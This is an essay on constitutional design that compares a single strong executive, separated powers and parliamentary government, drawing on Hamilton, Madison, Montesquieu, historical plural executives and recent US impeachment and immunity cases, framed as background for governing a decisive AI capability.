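# A single strong executive or separated powers: constitutional theory and the government of a decisive AI capability

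## The constitutional question and the three designs

A constitution settles who may use a government's power and on what conditions. Its designers face a trade-off. If they let a ruler decide and act quickly, that ruler can also escape the limits on the power and use it for purposes nobody authorized, which is called usurpation. If they divide the power so that several people must agree, those people may fail to make an urgent decision, which is called deadlock.

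Most of the argument concerns the executive, the branch that carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and deals with other states. Alexander Hamilton wanted it in the hands of one person. Such an executive has unity, meaning that its holder can use the power without anyone else's consent. Hamilton expected unity to produce energy, his word for the ability to decide and act quickly, firmly and, where needed, in secret. James Madison sought safety in rival offices, each able to resist the others. Parliamentary government is a third design, in which a strong executive keeps office only as long as the legislature wants it there. Any of these designs may include emergency powers, which an executive gains in a crisis and is supposed to give back afterwards.

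Some writers on artificial intelligence have turned to this old literature because they expect AI to concentrate power faster than existing limits can respond. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative scenario in which AI progress accelerates so sharply that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) determines what happens next in the world. Such a project would hold a decisive AI capability, meaning a system or group of systems that would let its controller overpower or outmanoeuvre every rival. The governing body is the people and offices with authority over that capability, whatever their legal form. Other writers start from existing governments. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, predicts a dramatic shift of power to the US executive, partly through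 new emergency powers and near-perfect automated enforcement of the law. DiNapoli (2026), replying to him, highlights his claim that the real limits on presidents have always been practical ones. If that is right, and AI removes the practical limits, the constitutional limits will matter much more.

### Separation of powers, and checks and balances

Separation of powers and checks and balances are different, though people often use the phrases interchangeably. Separation of powers means giving lawmaking, execution and judging to different bodies with different members. Checks and balances means giving each body some power over the others' acts, such as a veto, so that it can resist them. A country could have one without the other. For example, if a legislature, an executive and a court were each supreme in their own field and had no say in the others' fields, they would be separate but unchecked.

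Both ideas reached the American founders largely through Montesquieu, a French judge and political writer. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he argued for separation because a monarch or senate that both made and executed the laws might pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. If judges also made the law, they would have arbitrary control over the life and liberty of the people before them. He argued for checks in another chapter, observing that everyone with power is apt to abuse it and concluding that "power should be a check to power".

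Montesquieu wanted the executive to be able to block the legislature, which would otherwise give itself whatever authority it pleased. He did not want the legislature to have the same power over the executive, because the executive deals mostly in "momentary operations". The legislature could only examine afterwards how ministers had carried out its laws. He also wanted a monarch to head the executive, because a branch that always needs speed "is better administered by one than by many". Hamilton's single executive and Madison's separated powers therefore both have a precedent in the same chapter. Montesquieu also did not think legal arrangements were enough. According to *The Spirit of Separate Powers in Montesquieu* (2009), he admired the separation in English law but worried that the "extreme" liberty of the English could undermine it.

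Opponents of the proposed US Constitution argued that it violated Montesquieu's maxim of separation, because the president could veto bills and the Senate shared in making treaties and appointments. Madison replied in *The Federalist 47*, published on 30 January 1788 as one of the essays in which he, Hamilton and John Jay defended the Constitution. He agreed that all powers in the same hands were "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people had elected the holders. But Montesquieu had taken England as his model, and the departments there overlapped at many points. The king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament was also the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could not have meant to forbid each department a "partial agency" in the acts of the others. He read the maxim as saying only that whoever holds the whole power of one department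 must not also hold the whole power of another. The English king met this rule because he could veto every law but could not make one by himself.

Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, Madison went further and argued that separation could never last in practice unless the departments mixed enough to give each a constitutional control over the others. The critics had taken partial mixing for a breach of the rule, but Madison now presented it as the means of enforcing it. Mixing also brings a risk of deadlock, because a check that can block a decision creates what political scientists call a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is required to change a policy. That risk comes much more from these checks than from separation itself.

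### What the framers had already tried

The framers also argued from experience. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress held whatever executive powers the union had, and there was no separate executive. Virginia's delegates therefore brought a plan to the Philadelphia Convention in 1787 for a new national executive that would take over "the Executive powers of Congress", according to Madison's notes, which Teaching American History publishes as *The Design of the Executive*. The old arrangement was dangerous by Montesquieu's test because one body both made and executed the laws. Its weakness was the more pressing complaint, though, and the Virginia plan moved a good deal of authority from the states to the new government.

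The states did have executives, but most made them dependent on the legislature. In eight of the eleven state constitutions that Madison surveyed, the legislature chose the chief executive or had the larger say in the choice. He found that some of these constitutions mixed the powers so much that they violated the principle of separation they professed. New Jersey's governor, for instance, was also chancellor, a member of the highest court of appeals and president of one house of the legislature. Madison also found that none of the constitutions adequately provided for maintaining in practice the separation it set out on paper.

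Most governors also had to work with a council. An executive is plural if several people of equal rank share its power, or if one person holds the power but needs a council's consent. Most states had a plural executive by that definition, and Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70*, could think of only two exceptions. New York's council dealt only with appointments, and New Jersey's governor could consult his council but, as Hamilton read the state's constitution, did not have to follow its advice.

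Pennsylvania is the clearest example. The *Pennsylvania Constitution* of 1776, in Teaching American History's abridged text, gave "the supreme executive power" to a president and council together. The city of Philadelphia and eleven counties each elected one councillor to staggered terms, and every year the assembly and council jointly chose one of the twelve as president. Five councillors made a quorum. The president was commander in chief, but he could take command in person only on the council's advice and only for as long as it approved. After three successive years, a councillor had to leave the council for four, a rule meant to prevent "an inconvenient aristocracy". The drafters also considered blame, and let any councillor enter his dissent, with reasons, in the record. A Council of Censors, elected every seven years, was to inquire whether the legislature or the executive had taken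 powers that did not belong to it. According to *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, by the state's historical commission (PHMC), the council largely controlled the president.

Colonial memories help to explain this distrust. Benjamin Franklin chaired the convention that wrote the Pennsylvania text. Madison's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* reports that Franklin later told the delegates that the colony's governors had sold their assent to laws. Governors came to receive treasury orders payable to themselves regularly, along with the bills awaiting their signature. Even during attacks on the frontier, Franklin said, the governor would not agree to defence measures until the assembly exempted his estate from tax.

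### The Convention chooses one person

On 1 June 1787 James Wilson of Pennsylvania moved that the national executive consist of a single person. After a long pause, Franklin urged the delegates to give their opinions. Wilson argued that one magistrate would bring the most "energy, dispatch, and responsibility" to the office. Hamilton later defined responsibility as the public's ability to see who did a thing and to censure or punish that person.

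Edmund Randolph, who had presented the Virginia plan, called a single executive "the fœtus of monarchy". He saw no reason why three men should lack the vigour, dispatch and responsibility that Wilson expected of one, and he thought that more than one person would be better able to keep the office independent. Wilson replied that unity would be "the best safeguard against tyranny". *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* records his further argument that Americans had opposed Parliament, "a corrupt Multitude", and not the king. This was a strained reading of recent history, since the Declaration of Independence is mostly a list of charges against George III.

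Roger Sherman of Connecticut disagreed with both men. He saw the executive as only a means of carrying out the legislature's will, and he called its independence from the legislature "the very essence of tyranny". He therefore wanted the legislature to appoint the executive, hold it to account and decide from time to time how many people it should contain.

When the debate resumed on 4 June, Wilson had a better argument against a committee of three. He said an odd number works in a court because a lawsuit has two sides, but executive questions commonly have many, so three members might hold three different opinions. He added that all thirteen states had a single magistrate at their head. Sherman granted this but claimed that none of those magistrates could act without a council (an overstatement, if Hamilton was right about New York and New Jersey). Hugh Williamson of North Carolina, who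 according to King saw "no true difference" between one person with a council and an executive of three, asked whether Wilson meant to add a council. Wilson said he did not, because a council "oftener serves to cover, than prevent malpractices". Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts, who had favoured a council three days earlier, said that in military matters a triple executive would be a general with three heads.

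The states voted seven to three for a single executive, with New York, Delaware and Maryland against. Among Virginia's delegates, Madison and George Washington voted for it and Randolph voted against it.

The delegates were much less willing to give this one person large powers. Wilson and Hamilton proposed that same day that the executive should have an absolute veto over legislation, and all ten states present refused. They settled on a veto that two-thirds of each house could override. Pierce Butler of South Carolina said he would have acted very differently on the single executive if he had expected it to come with a complete veto. George Mason of Virginia thought the Convention might have trusted a plural executive with more power. The vote for a single executive was in part a bargain, in which the delegates gave the office less power because one person would hold it.

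### Allies in 1788, opponents in 1793

Hamilton and Madison were allies who differed by degrees while the Constitution was being written and ratified, though later accounts tend to sort them into rival camps, one for a strong president and one for divided power. Madison voted for the single executive, and he opposed the absolute veto partly because he believed that requiring a large enough share of each house for an override would serve the same purpose. In *The Federalist 51*, the classic statement of checks and balances, which Hamilton also claimed to have written, Madison allowed that the executive's weakness might require "that it should be fortified". When Hamilton praised unity in *The Federalist 70*, he was answering people who wanted a plural executive, not attacking Congress, as The New Republic points out in criticising a White House memo by the lawyer John Yoo.

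The open break came over foreign policy. In April 1793 President Washington proclaimed that the United States would stay neutral in the war between Britain and revolutionary France, although a treaty made France an American ally. Critics said he had no authority to do this. Hamilton defended him in *Pacificus No. 1*, arguing that a declaration of neutrality must belong to the executive because it neither makes law nor decides a lawsuit. He added that the Constitution gives Congress only the legislative powers "herein granted" but vests "The Executive Power" in the president without that restriction. He concluded that the president holds the nation's whole executive power except where the text makes an exception, and that the particular powers listed afterwards are examples and clarifications. He counted the Senate's share in treaties and Congress's right to declare war among the exceptions.

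Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, begged Madison to answer Hamilton and "cut him to pieces", in a letter quoted in a modern edition of the exchange, Hamilton and Madison (2002). Madison wrote as Helvidius. In "Helvidius" No. I, he argued that to execute is to carry out laws that already exist. A treaty has the force of a new law, and a declaration of war repeals the laws of peace that conflict with it, so neither making treaties nor declaring war can be executive by nature. He suspected that Hamilton had taken the idea that they were executive from the prerogatives of the British crown. He then quoted Hamilton's own essay, number 75 of *The Federalist*, which had placed the treaty power outside the executive class. He also made a practical objection, that those who conduct a war are not safe judges of whether to start, continue or end one. In *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4*, he called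 war "the true nurse of executive aggrandizement", because it puts troops, money, appointments and glory at the disposal of one person.

Hamilton had the stronger argument about the wording, and Madison about incentives. But Hamilton conceded in passing the point that matters most for later disputes. He wrote that Congress remained free to decide on war, but that the president could first create "an antecedent state of things" that ought to weigh in its decision. The party that may act first can therefore narrow the choices of the party that must consent, even when every formal check stays in place.

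Neither Hamilton nor Madison disputed that there should be a single executive. Madison thought Congress had already settled by statute the president's power to dismiss subordinates, and that this power had nothing in common with a power to make war. The dismissal power later became the main point of dispute. Unitary executive theory, which relies on Hamilton's reading of the clause that vests the executive power, holds that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises that power. It therefore conflicts with for-cause protection, which allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

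### Parliamentary government

The third design, parliamentary government, joins the executive and legislative powers that the American framers separated. The head of government and the other ministers normally come from the legislature's majority and stay in office while they keep its support. Parliament keeps or dismisses them through a confidence vote. Britain's system was not yet fully parliamentary in the framers' time, because the king chose his ministers and, as Hamilton noted, could ignore their advice. The English journalist Walter Bagehot described the mature system in 1867. At Philadelphia, Sherman came closest to it by proposing an executive appointed by and answerable to the legislature alone. Montesquieu had warned that liberty would end if the executive power went to people selected from the legislature, because the same people would always be able to share in both powers. Parliamentary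 government accepts this union of powers and relies for its safety on the legislature's ability to remove the government at any time.

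## The case for one person in charge, and its record

### Hamilton's argument

Hamilton made his fullest case for a single executive in *The Federalist 70*, published in a New York newspaper on 15 March 1788. He began with the premise that a government that carries out its laws badly is a bad government, however good it looks on paper. He concluded that any sensible person would want an energetic executive, then asked what produces that energy and how far a republic can combine it with safety.

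Hamilton listed four ingredients of energy: unity, the one the essay defends at length; duration, meaning a long enough term of office; adequate support, which in practice means a salary that the legislature cannot cut to put pressure on the office-holder; and competent powers, meaning enough legal authority to do the job. He also listed two ingredients of safety. The executive must depend on the people, as a president does through elections, and must be responsible to them. Hamilton recommended all six together, so a single ruler who never faced an election, or whom nobody could punish, might have energy but would fail his test of safety.

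In one of the essays excerpted as *Federalist 68, 70, 72*, Hamilton linked the length of a president's term to the right to stand again. He argued that a president needs time to see his measures through, and the public needs time to judge them. A president forced out by law after a fixed period would have less reason to behave well, because good conduct could not earn him another term. Frequent changes of president would also make the government unstable, since new leaders like to undo their predecessors' work.

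Hamilton gave three arguments for unity itself, which rest on different facts and can fail separately. The argument from speed is that one person can decide, act and keep secrets better than several, and that each additional person makes these things harder. His explanation was partly psychological. People often oppose a plan because they did not help make it, or because they dislike the people who planned it. If they were consulted and disapproved, they come to feel that their honour depends on defeating it. Equals in office are also rivals, and the public may split into factions behind them. A single magistrate who needs a council's consent has similar trouble, because a clever faction in the council can obstruct the whole administration, and even honest differences of opinion slow it down.

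Hamilton argued that outsiders cannot tell who is at fault when several people share a decision. When New York's governor and his appointments council chose someone plainly unfit, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed him for the nomination. Hamilton thought public censure mattered more than legal punishment, because officials become untrustworthy much more often than they become criminal. He accepted that a council made sense in Britain, where the law held the king blameless and only his advisers could answer for what he did. In a republic the chief magistrate could answer for himself, and a council would help him avoid blame.

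Hamilton also made a less familiar argument, that a small group in power can collude. He was answering the belief behind the state councils, that power is safer in several hands than in one. Numbers protect the public, he argued, only when a group is too large to conspire easily. The proposed councils would have had six to twelve members, few enough for an artful leader to unite. By pooling their reputations and influence, the members would become more dangerous than any one of them alone, and a single executive would be watched more closely. On this view, the danger of usurpation rises as an executive grows from one person to a handful, and falls again only when the group is so large that it is too slow to govern.

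The arguments from speed and collusion are in tension, since colleagues who cannot agree on routine business are unlikely to conspire. Hamilton could answer that whether a group quarrels or conspires depends on whether its members' interests coincide. French and Yugoslav history, discussed below, shows that both can happen at once, when some members of an executive conspire against the others.

Hamilton's case for speed applies to carrying out decisions, not to legislating. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement encourages care and restrains the majority. A legislative dispute also ends with the vote, since the result is a law and resistance to it is punishable, whereas a dispute inside the executive can hamper a measure from start to finish, with no benefit in return. His argument therefore does not support letting one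 person settle questions that a legislature ought to settle slowly, and much of the later debate about presidents concerns which questions those are.

### Speed, and four plural executives

Hamilton admitted that the experience of other nations offered little guidance on plural executives, but he thought the evidence that existed counted against them. The Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, tried having two generals at its head and went back to one. Rome elected two consuls each year with equal authority, and Hamilton found many quarrels between them that harmed the republic and no particular benefit from having two. He was surprised that the quarrels were not worse, and offered two explanations for this. The consuls mostly came from the patricians, the old aristocracy, and shared an interest in defending its privileges against the plebeians, the rest of the citizens. Later, as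 Rome's territory grew, the consuls regularly divided the work by lot, with one governing the city while the other commanded in the provinces.

Hamilton's reading of the Roman consulship is one-sided. The main benefit of a second consul would be that neither man made himself king, and historians don't record usurpations that never happened. Rome kept the arrangement for more than four centuries. Hamilton's explanation of how it lasted is more useful than his verdict on it. He argued that the consuls got along when they shared interests and had separate jobs, so each could usually act alone in his own field.

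The French constitution of 1795 gave executive power to five directors, because its drafters feared both a king and another revolutionary dictatorship. The lower legislative chamber nominated candidates, the upper chamber chose among them, and one director left office each year. The directors could neither veto laws nor dissolve the chambers, and the chambers could remove a director early only by putting him on trial. After royalists did well in the elections of 1797, three directors brought troops into Paris on 4 September and ousted the other two. Lazare Carnot fled, and the remaining three deported François Barthélemy and annulled the elections in 49 departments. In June 1799 the chambers forced out three directors. In November two directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès and Roger Ducos, joined General Napoleon Bonaparte in a coup that abolished the Directory. A constitution issued the next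 month named three consuls but gave the final decision to the first of them, Bonaparte.

The Directory bears out Hamilton's prediction that rivals at the head of a state will divide it into factions. It is weaker evidence that a plural executive is slow. The three directors of 1797 moved fast enough to surprise their opponents overnight, and French armies under the Directory won a major war in Italy. The Directory's more serious defect was that the directors and the chambers had no lawful way to end a conflict with each other, so both sides resorted to purges.

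Yugoslavia is a clearer case of deadlock. Josip Broz Tito, who had led the communist state since the Second World War, died in May 1980, and a collective presidency took over as head of state and commander of the armed forces. Each of the six republics and two provinces sent one member (the head of the ruling party also had a seat until the late 1980s), and the chair rotated every year. By 1989 Slobodan Milošević, the leader of Serbia, controlled the votes of Serbia, its two provinces and Montenegro. These were four of the eight votes, enough to block a decision but not to make one. In May 1991 his bloc refused to confirm the Croatian member, Stipe Mesić, when his turn came to take the chair. The chair was still empty when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June and fighting began in Slovenia two days later. Mesić took it at the start of July, under pressure from the European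 Community. In October the Serbian bloc met without the other members and claimed the presidency's powers.

The same voting rule had earlier prevented a seizure of power. In March 1991 the army asked the presidency for a state of emergency and failed to get the five votes it needed. A single president who sympathized with the army could have agreed immediately. One president would probably not have held the country together anyway. He would have had to come from one of the republics, and by 1991 some of the others would probably not have obeyed him. The presidency's members answered to governments that wanted different states, and that conflict would have existed whatever form the executive took.

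Switzerland is the main counterexample to the argument from speed. Seven people of equal rank have governed it since 1848. According to About Switzerland's *The Federal Council*, the Federal Assembly, the two chambers of parliament sitting together, elects them every four years, and each member takes the presidency for one year in order of seniority. Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, describes that presidency as largely ceremonial and coordinating. Switzerland has no prime minister, and its constitution requires the seven to decide collectively.

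Several features help explain why this body has lasted when the others did not. Each councillor runs a department, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *A collegiate group since 1848*, so one person is in charge of most daily business, much as when the Roman consuls divided their work. One parliament elects all seven councillors, whereas each Yugoslav member owed his seat to a separate republic. Parliament cannot dismiss a councillor mid-term, and the councillors cannot dissolve parliament, an arrangement like the French one of 1795. But the main Swiss parties share the seats, so an election that strengthens one does not threaten to drive the others from power. Under a rule of collegiality, all seven councillors also publicly defend each decision, even if they argued against it. This directly addresses Hamilton's worry that a colleague who loses the argument will sabotage the result.

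One party held all seven seats on the Swiss Federal Council in 1848, and a second party entered only in 1891. According to Swissinfo's *How are Swiss government members elected?*, the four largest parties agreed in 1959 to divide the seats according to their strength in parliament. The Council therefore had more than forty years to develop its habits while its members, like the patrician consuls, were on the same side. A new country could adopt the Swiss rules more easily than it could reproduce that long period of one-party government.

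The results are good by some measures. Swissinfo's *The strengths of a ‘weak’ Swiss government* counts 121 ministers since 1848, against as many as 1,300 sworn in in Italy since 1946, and cites a University of Bern study that attributes much of this stability to the public's very high trust in the Council. However, low turnover does not prove that the Council makes good decisions, and with only seven departments, each minister has a heavy load. *The Federal Council*, a 2025 interview in the university's magazine uniAKTUELL, mentions a huge workload and a lack of autonomy as drawbacks of the office.

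The Swiss have also made exceptions for urgent matters. The president may order precautionary measures in such cases, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council*. The full Council can also move quickly, as it did in March 2023, when it gave emergency legal backing within days to UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse, a failing bank. For military command, though, the Swiss rely on one person. On the eve of the Second World War, the Federal Assembly elected a general, Henri Guisan, to lead the army. Switzerland stayed out of that war, so the Council has not had to direct a government through the kind of long foreign war Hamilton had in mind.

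The argument from speed therefore holds for commanding forces and for other operations where orders must follow one another within hours. It also holds where the members of an executive answer to rival constituencies, as they did in Yugoslavia. It does not hold for government in general. A small group can govern well if one body chooses all its members, each member has a separate job, those who lose an argument accept the result, and one member may take temporary measures when the others cannot meet in time.

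### Blame, and the punishment of presidents

Switzerland's collegial government makes it harder to hold individual ministers responsible. Its official communications begin "The Federal Council has decided", as Swissinfo notes, and the public may never learn which ministers were in favour. Hamilton expected a single president to solve this problem, because the public would know whom to blame and could then censure or punish him. But even when the public knows whom to blame, someone must still be able and willing to impose the penalty. The United States has tried to penalize its presidents through impeachment, prosecution and elections.

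Impeachment is a formal charge that the House of Representatives brings by a simple majority vote. The Senate then tries the president. Conviction requires two-thirds of the senators present and removes the president from office. The House has impeached presidents four times, and the Senate has acquitted them every time.

| President | Senate verdict | Charges | Largest vote to convict | Votes needed |
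|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson | 1868 | Mainly dismissing the secretary of war in defiance of a statute | 35 | 36 |
| Bill Clinton | 1999 | Perjury and obstruction of justice | 50 | 67 |
| Donald Trump | 2020 | Abuse of power and obstruction of Congress | 48 | 67 |
| Donald Trump | 2021 | Incitement of insurrection | 57 | 67 |

The record shows how hard it is to convict a president whose party stands by him, although some acquittals are right because some charges deserve to fail. Richard Nixon's case came closest to success. He resigned in August 1974, after tape recordings had shown that he misused his office to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary and leading Republicans had told him that he would lose in the Senate. Hamilton's argument worked as he hoped in that case, because the tapes tied one identifiable person to the misconduct and his own party abandoned him.

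Later events suggest that such a break is uncommon. In September 2026 the House voted 232 to 147 to dismiss an impeachment resolution against Trump (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, *Democrat Effort To Impeach Trump Fails In House*, 2026). The resolution charged him with using the immigration and border agencies as paramilitary forces, according to *147 Members of Congress Vote to Advance Articles of Impeachment Against President* (Malter, 2026), an account by a group that campaigns for his removal. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats, easily enough to impeach, but only 54 Senate seats, by the count in Asianet Newsable's *Winning Both Houses Was the Easy Part*. To convict, they would need at least thirteen votes from outside their party if every senator voted. By the end of November the party's leaders were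 preparing investigations of the administration, and Political Wire's *Democrats Say Impeaching Trump Isn’t Their First Priority* (2026) reported that impeachment would have to wait.

Some members of Congress turned to the president's subordinates instead. In November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to send impeachment articles against the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, back to a committee, which blocked them for the time being. The articles concerned, among other things, a war with Iran that Congress had not approved and the military's seizure of Venezuela's leader at Trump's direction. Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, objected in Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House* that making Hegseth "the scapegoat" would shift the blame away from Congress and, "frankly, President Trump". His objection also helped protect a member of his party's administration, but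 he had identified a gap in Hamilton's argument. Although a single president has no equals to blame, his opponents may pursue his subordinates simply because he is harder to hold to account.

Prosecuting a president who has left office should be easier, because it does not require the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 69* that a president, unlike a king, would be "liable to prosecution and punishment in the ordinary course of law". No prosecutor tested this until August 2023, when a federal grand jury indicted Trump for conspiring to overturn the result of the 2020 election. Trump argued that a former president could not be tried for official acts.

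Six Supreme Court justices largely agreed with him in *Trump v. United States* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts divided a president's conduct into three classes. A president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that belong to the president alone, such as pardoning offenders or recognizing foreign governments. A president has at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, out to the "outer perimeter" of the president's responsibilities, and prosecutors can overcome that presumption only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts. Courts may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use immune acts as evidence of other crimes, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not join the part of the opinion on evidence.

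The indictment alleged that Trump had pressed the Justice Department to open sham investigations of election fraud and had threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who resisted. The Court held that he was absolutely immune for those discussions, even if the purpose was improper, because the choice of what to investigate belongs to the executive. It held that his pressure on the vice president was presumptively immune and sent the rest of the case back to the trial court.

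Roberts relied on *The Federalist 70* to argue that the framers wanted an energetic president. The Court had already protected former presidents from damages in 1982, and he reasoned that the threat of prison would make a president even more hesitant than the threat of damages. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on *The Federalist 69*. She argued that the ruling would shield any use of official power, even for the most corrupt purpose. She also pointed out that Gerald Ford's pardon of Nixon in 1974 made sense only if a former president could be prosecuted for what he had done in office.

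Roberts had a point about energy, since a president who expects his successor to prosecute him may avoid decisions the country needs. But *The Federalist 70* is a weak authority for immunity. In the same essay Hamilton wrote that in a republic every magistrate ought to be personally responsible for his behaviour in office, and he used this as a reason not to give the president a council. The ruling relied on his argument for energy but weakened responsibility, one of the two conditions he thought made energy safe.

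Trump's two escapes also depended on each other. At his second impeachment trial, held after he left office, many Republican senators questioned whether they could try a former president. His lawyers assured the Senate that an acquittal would not put him above the law, because a former president can be tried in court "like any other citizen". When prosecutors later charged him, his lawyers argued that he was immune from prosecution for official acts. The federal case ended in November 2024, after his re-election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents, and state charges in Georgia ended a year later, according to background in Omni's *Demokrater tvekar om nytt riksrättsförsök mot Trump*. Hamilton had complained that a governor and his council could each blame the other for a bad decision. In Trump's case, the Senate could leave punishment to the courts, which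 then narrowed the range of acts they would punish.

The remaining sanction is election, which Hamilton considered more important. Voters removed Trump in 2020 and returned him in 2024, but they cannot elect him again. The Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, although Trump has floated the idea of a third term, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Impeachment Lawyer Says a Third Trial Would Be Pointless*. Good conduct can no longer earn a second-term president another term, which is the situation Hamilton warned about. Voters can still punish the president's party, as they did in November 2026, but then the party bears the consequences of the president's decisions.

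So the argument from blame holds only in part. Having a single leader usually makes it easier to see who was in charge, which helps voters as long as that person can stand again. It leads to punishment only if another body can act against the leader without his allies' votes and the law has not exempted the conduct.

### Collusion, and the president who overthrew a republic

Hamilton's example of a dangerous small group was the decemvirs, ten men whom Rome empowered in the middle of the fifth century BC to write down its laws. He thought that once they exceeded their authority, they were more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone. A few years after Hamilton wrote, the twelve members of France's Committee of Public Safety directed the Terror of 1793–94. Both examples show that a group can be tyrannical, but they are less useful for comparing a group with one person,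 because other conditions were abnormal too. Rome, for instance, had suspended its regular magistracies during the decemvirs' rule, so there were no consuls or tribunes to resist them.

Hamilton supported the claim that one person is safer with a line borrowed from Jean-Louis De Lolme, a Genevan writer on the English constitution, that executive power is "more easily confined when it is one". De Lolme had reason to distrust small councils. In his native Geneva, according to Liberty Fund's *De Lolme and the English Constitution*, a Council of Twenty-Five controlled what the assembly of citizens could vote on. De Lolme wrote that the citizens had lost almost everything except the pleasure of being called sovereign.

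Part of his reasoning was that when several officials with different titles share the executive power, people cannot tell which of them is causing their troubles. When they restrain one office, the abuse reappears in another. The English had for centuries had only the king to restrain, and each abuse showed them what limit to add next, from Magna Carta in 1215 to the Bill of Rights in 1689. He thought that legislative power, by contrast, had to be divided among parts that could stop one another, because a legislature can repeal any limit it sets on itself.

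De Lolme attached conditions to this claim that Hamilton left out. The English king depended on the people's representatives for money. His powers were great, but everyone knew what they were. Because the crown was permanent and hereditary, no other politician could hope to gain it, so even the most powerful subjects had an interest in keeping it limited. De Lolme gave the example of the Duke of Marlborough, a victorious general at the head of an army, whose political opponents had him dismissed in 1711. Marlborough gave up his command without resistance because, De Lolme explained, he knew his officers would have turned against him if he had tried to keep it.

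De Lolme feared a different figure, the popular favourite. He wrote that the people of a republic heap honours on someone they admire, lose track of how much power he has, and discover too late that he has become their master. In England such a man could become a minister or a lord, but the executive power would still belong to the king. An elected president can be both the popular favourite and the sole holder of the executive power, so De Lolme's argument for a single king does not carry over to a single president without further support.

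In December 1848 French voters elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, president of the Second Republic with about three-quarters of the vote. The constitution gave him a four-year term and required him to wait another four years before standing again. He had no power to dissolve the single-chamber Assembly. The drafters had tried to prevent a coup. If a president dissolved the Assembly anyway or obstructed its work, he was guilty of high treason and lost office at once, citizens had a duty to disobey him, and executive power passed to the Assembly.

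He first tried to stay in office lawfully. In July 1851 the Assembly voted 446 to 278 to revise the constitution, which could have allowed him to stand again, but a revision needed three-quarters of the votes. He had already dismissed General Nicolas Changarnier, who commanded the troops in Paris and sided with the Assembly's majority, and in October he made a loyal general minister of war. On 2 December 1851 soldiers occupied the Assembly's building, and police arrested leading deputies and generals in their homes. About 220 deputies met elsewhere in Paris and voted to depose him, as the constitution provided, but troops arrested them too. Police sent the judges of the high court away when they met to try him. After the army had crushed resistance in Paris and the provinces, he held a plebiscite, claimed more than seven million votes in his favour, and became emperor a year later.

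Everyone in France knew who was responsible for the coup, the constitution specified what should happen to him, and deputies and judges tried to enforce it. Hamilton had also argued that one man cannot gather as much influence as a group can. But a president who appoints ministers and generals does not need colleagues of equal rank, because he can choose his accomplices and promote them.

A defender of Hamilton could fairly reply that France had left out part of his design, the president's right to stand for re-election. In *The Federalist 72* he warned that an ambitious man barred by law from returning to office would be strongly tempted to hold on to power at any personal risk. Alexis de Tocqueville helped to draft the French constitution and supported its ban on immediate re-election, but later regretted the ban in his *Recollections*. A right to stand again might have removed the immediate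 motive for the coup, but it would not have made the office safe, because the same man could have sought a third and a fourth term with the same generals in place.

Within about fifty years France had tried an executive of five and an executive of one. Each came into conflict with the legislature and had no lawful way to settle it under the constitution, and each ended when a Bonaparte seized power with the army's help. Hamilton was right that a handful of people is no protection against usurpation, since some of them can seize power from the rest. His claim that one person is safer than a handful holds only under conditions close to De Lolme's. Others must control the money, the office must have known limits, and powerful people must expect to lose if its holder escapes those limits. Above all, the soldiers must be unwilling to follow him if he tries. Marlborough believed that his officers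 would refuse, but Louis-Napoléon had spent a year securing the support of his officers before he seized power.

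## Rival branches that check one another, and where the checks fail

### Madison's mechanism

The French constitution of 1848 specified what should happen to a president who dissolved the Assembly, but President Louis-Napoléon overthrew the constitution anyway. Madison had argued in *The Federalist 48* that a strong branch of government will exceed its written limits unless the weaker branches can stop it. He called such limits "parchment barriers" and thought that most American state constitutions had relied on them far too much.

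Madison thought the legislature was the strong branch in the American states. Americans had learned to fear kings, but their governors had short terms and limited powers, and people would quickly notice if a governor exceeded them. A legislature's powers were wider and less clearly defined, so it could hide an encroachment in a complicated law. It also had a strong influence over the pay of officials in the other branches.

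His evidence came from two states. Virginia's constitution declared that the three departments should be separate, but Thomas Jefferson, who had been its governor, reported that the legislature routinely directed the executive and decided disputes that belonged to the courts. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were unlikely to object. If they did, the legislature could turn its decision into a statute that bound them. Jefferson did not think the legislature's many members made it safer, because "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

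Pennsylvania's Council of Censors investigated breaches of the constitution in 1783 and 1784. It found that the assembly had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and taken over executive powers. The Censors could report these breaches only after they had happened. They also found many breaches by the executive council. Madison attributed most of these to the war or to the legislature's wishes, but he also blamed the council's size. Its members did not answer individually for what the council did, and he thought they took risks that one person or a few people would have avoided. He and Hamilton agreed on this point.

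Five days later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison argued that to back up the written limits, each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, such as a veto, and its members need a personal motive to use those means. He expected their wish for power and importance to supply that motive: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants to matter will defend the Senate, even if he is not public-spirited, because his own importance depends on it.

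Members of a branch will not resist another branch if they owe it their positions or salaries. Madison therefore wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no power over their pay. He made an exception for choosing judges, because they need special qualifications and should be chosen by the method most likely to find qualified people, and because judges who hold office permanently soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

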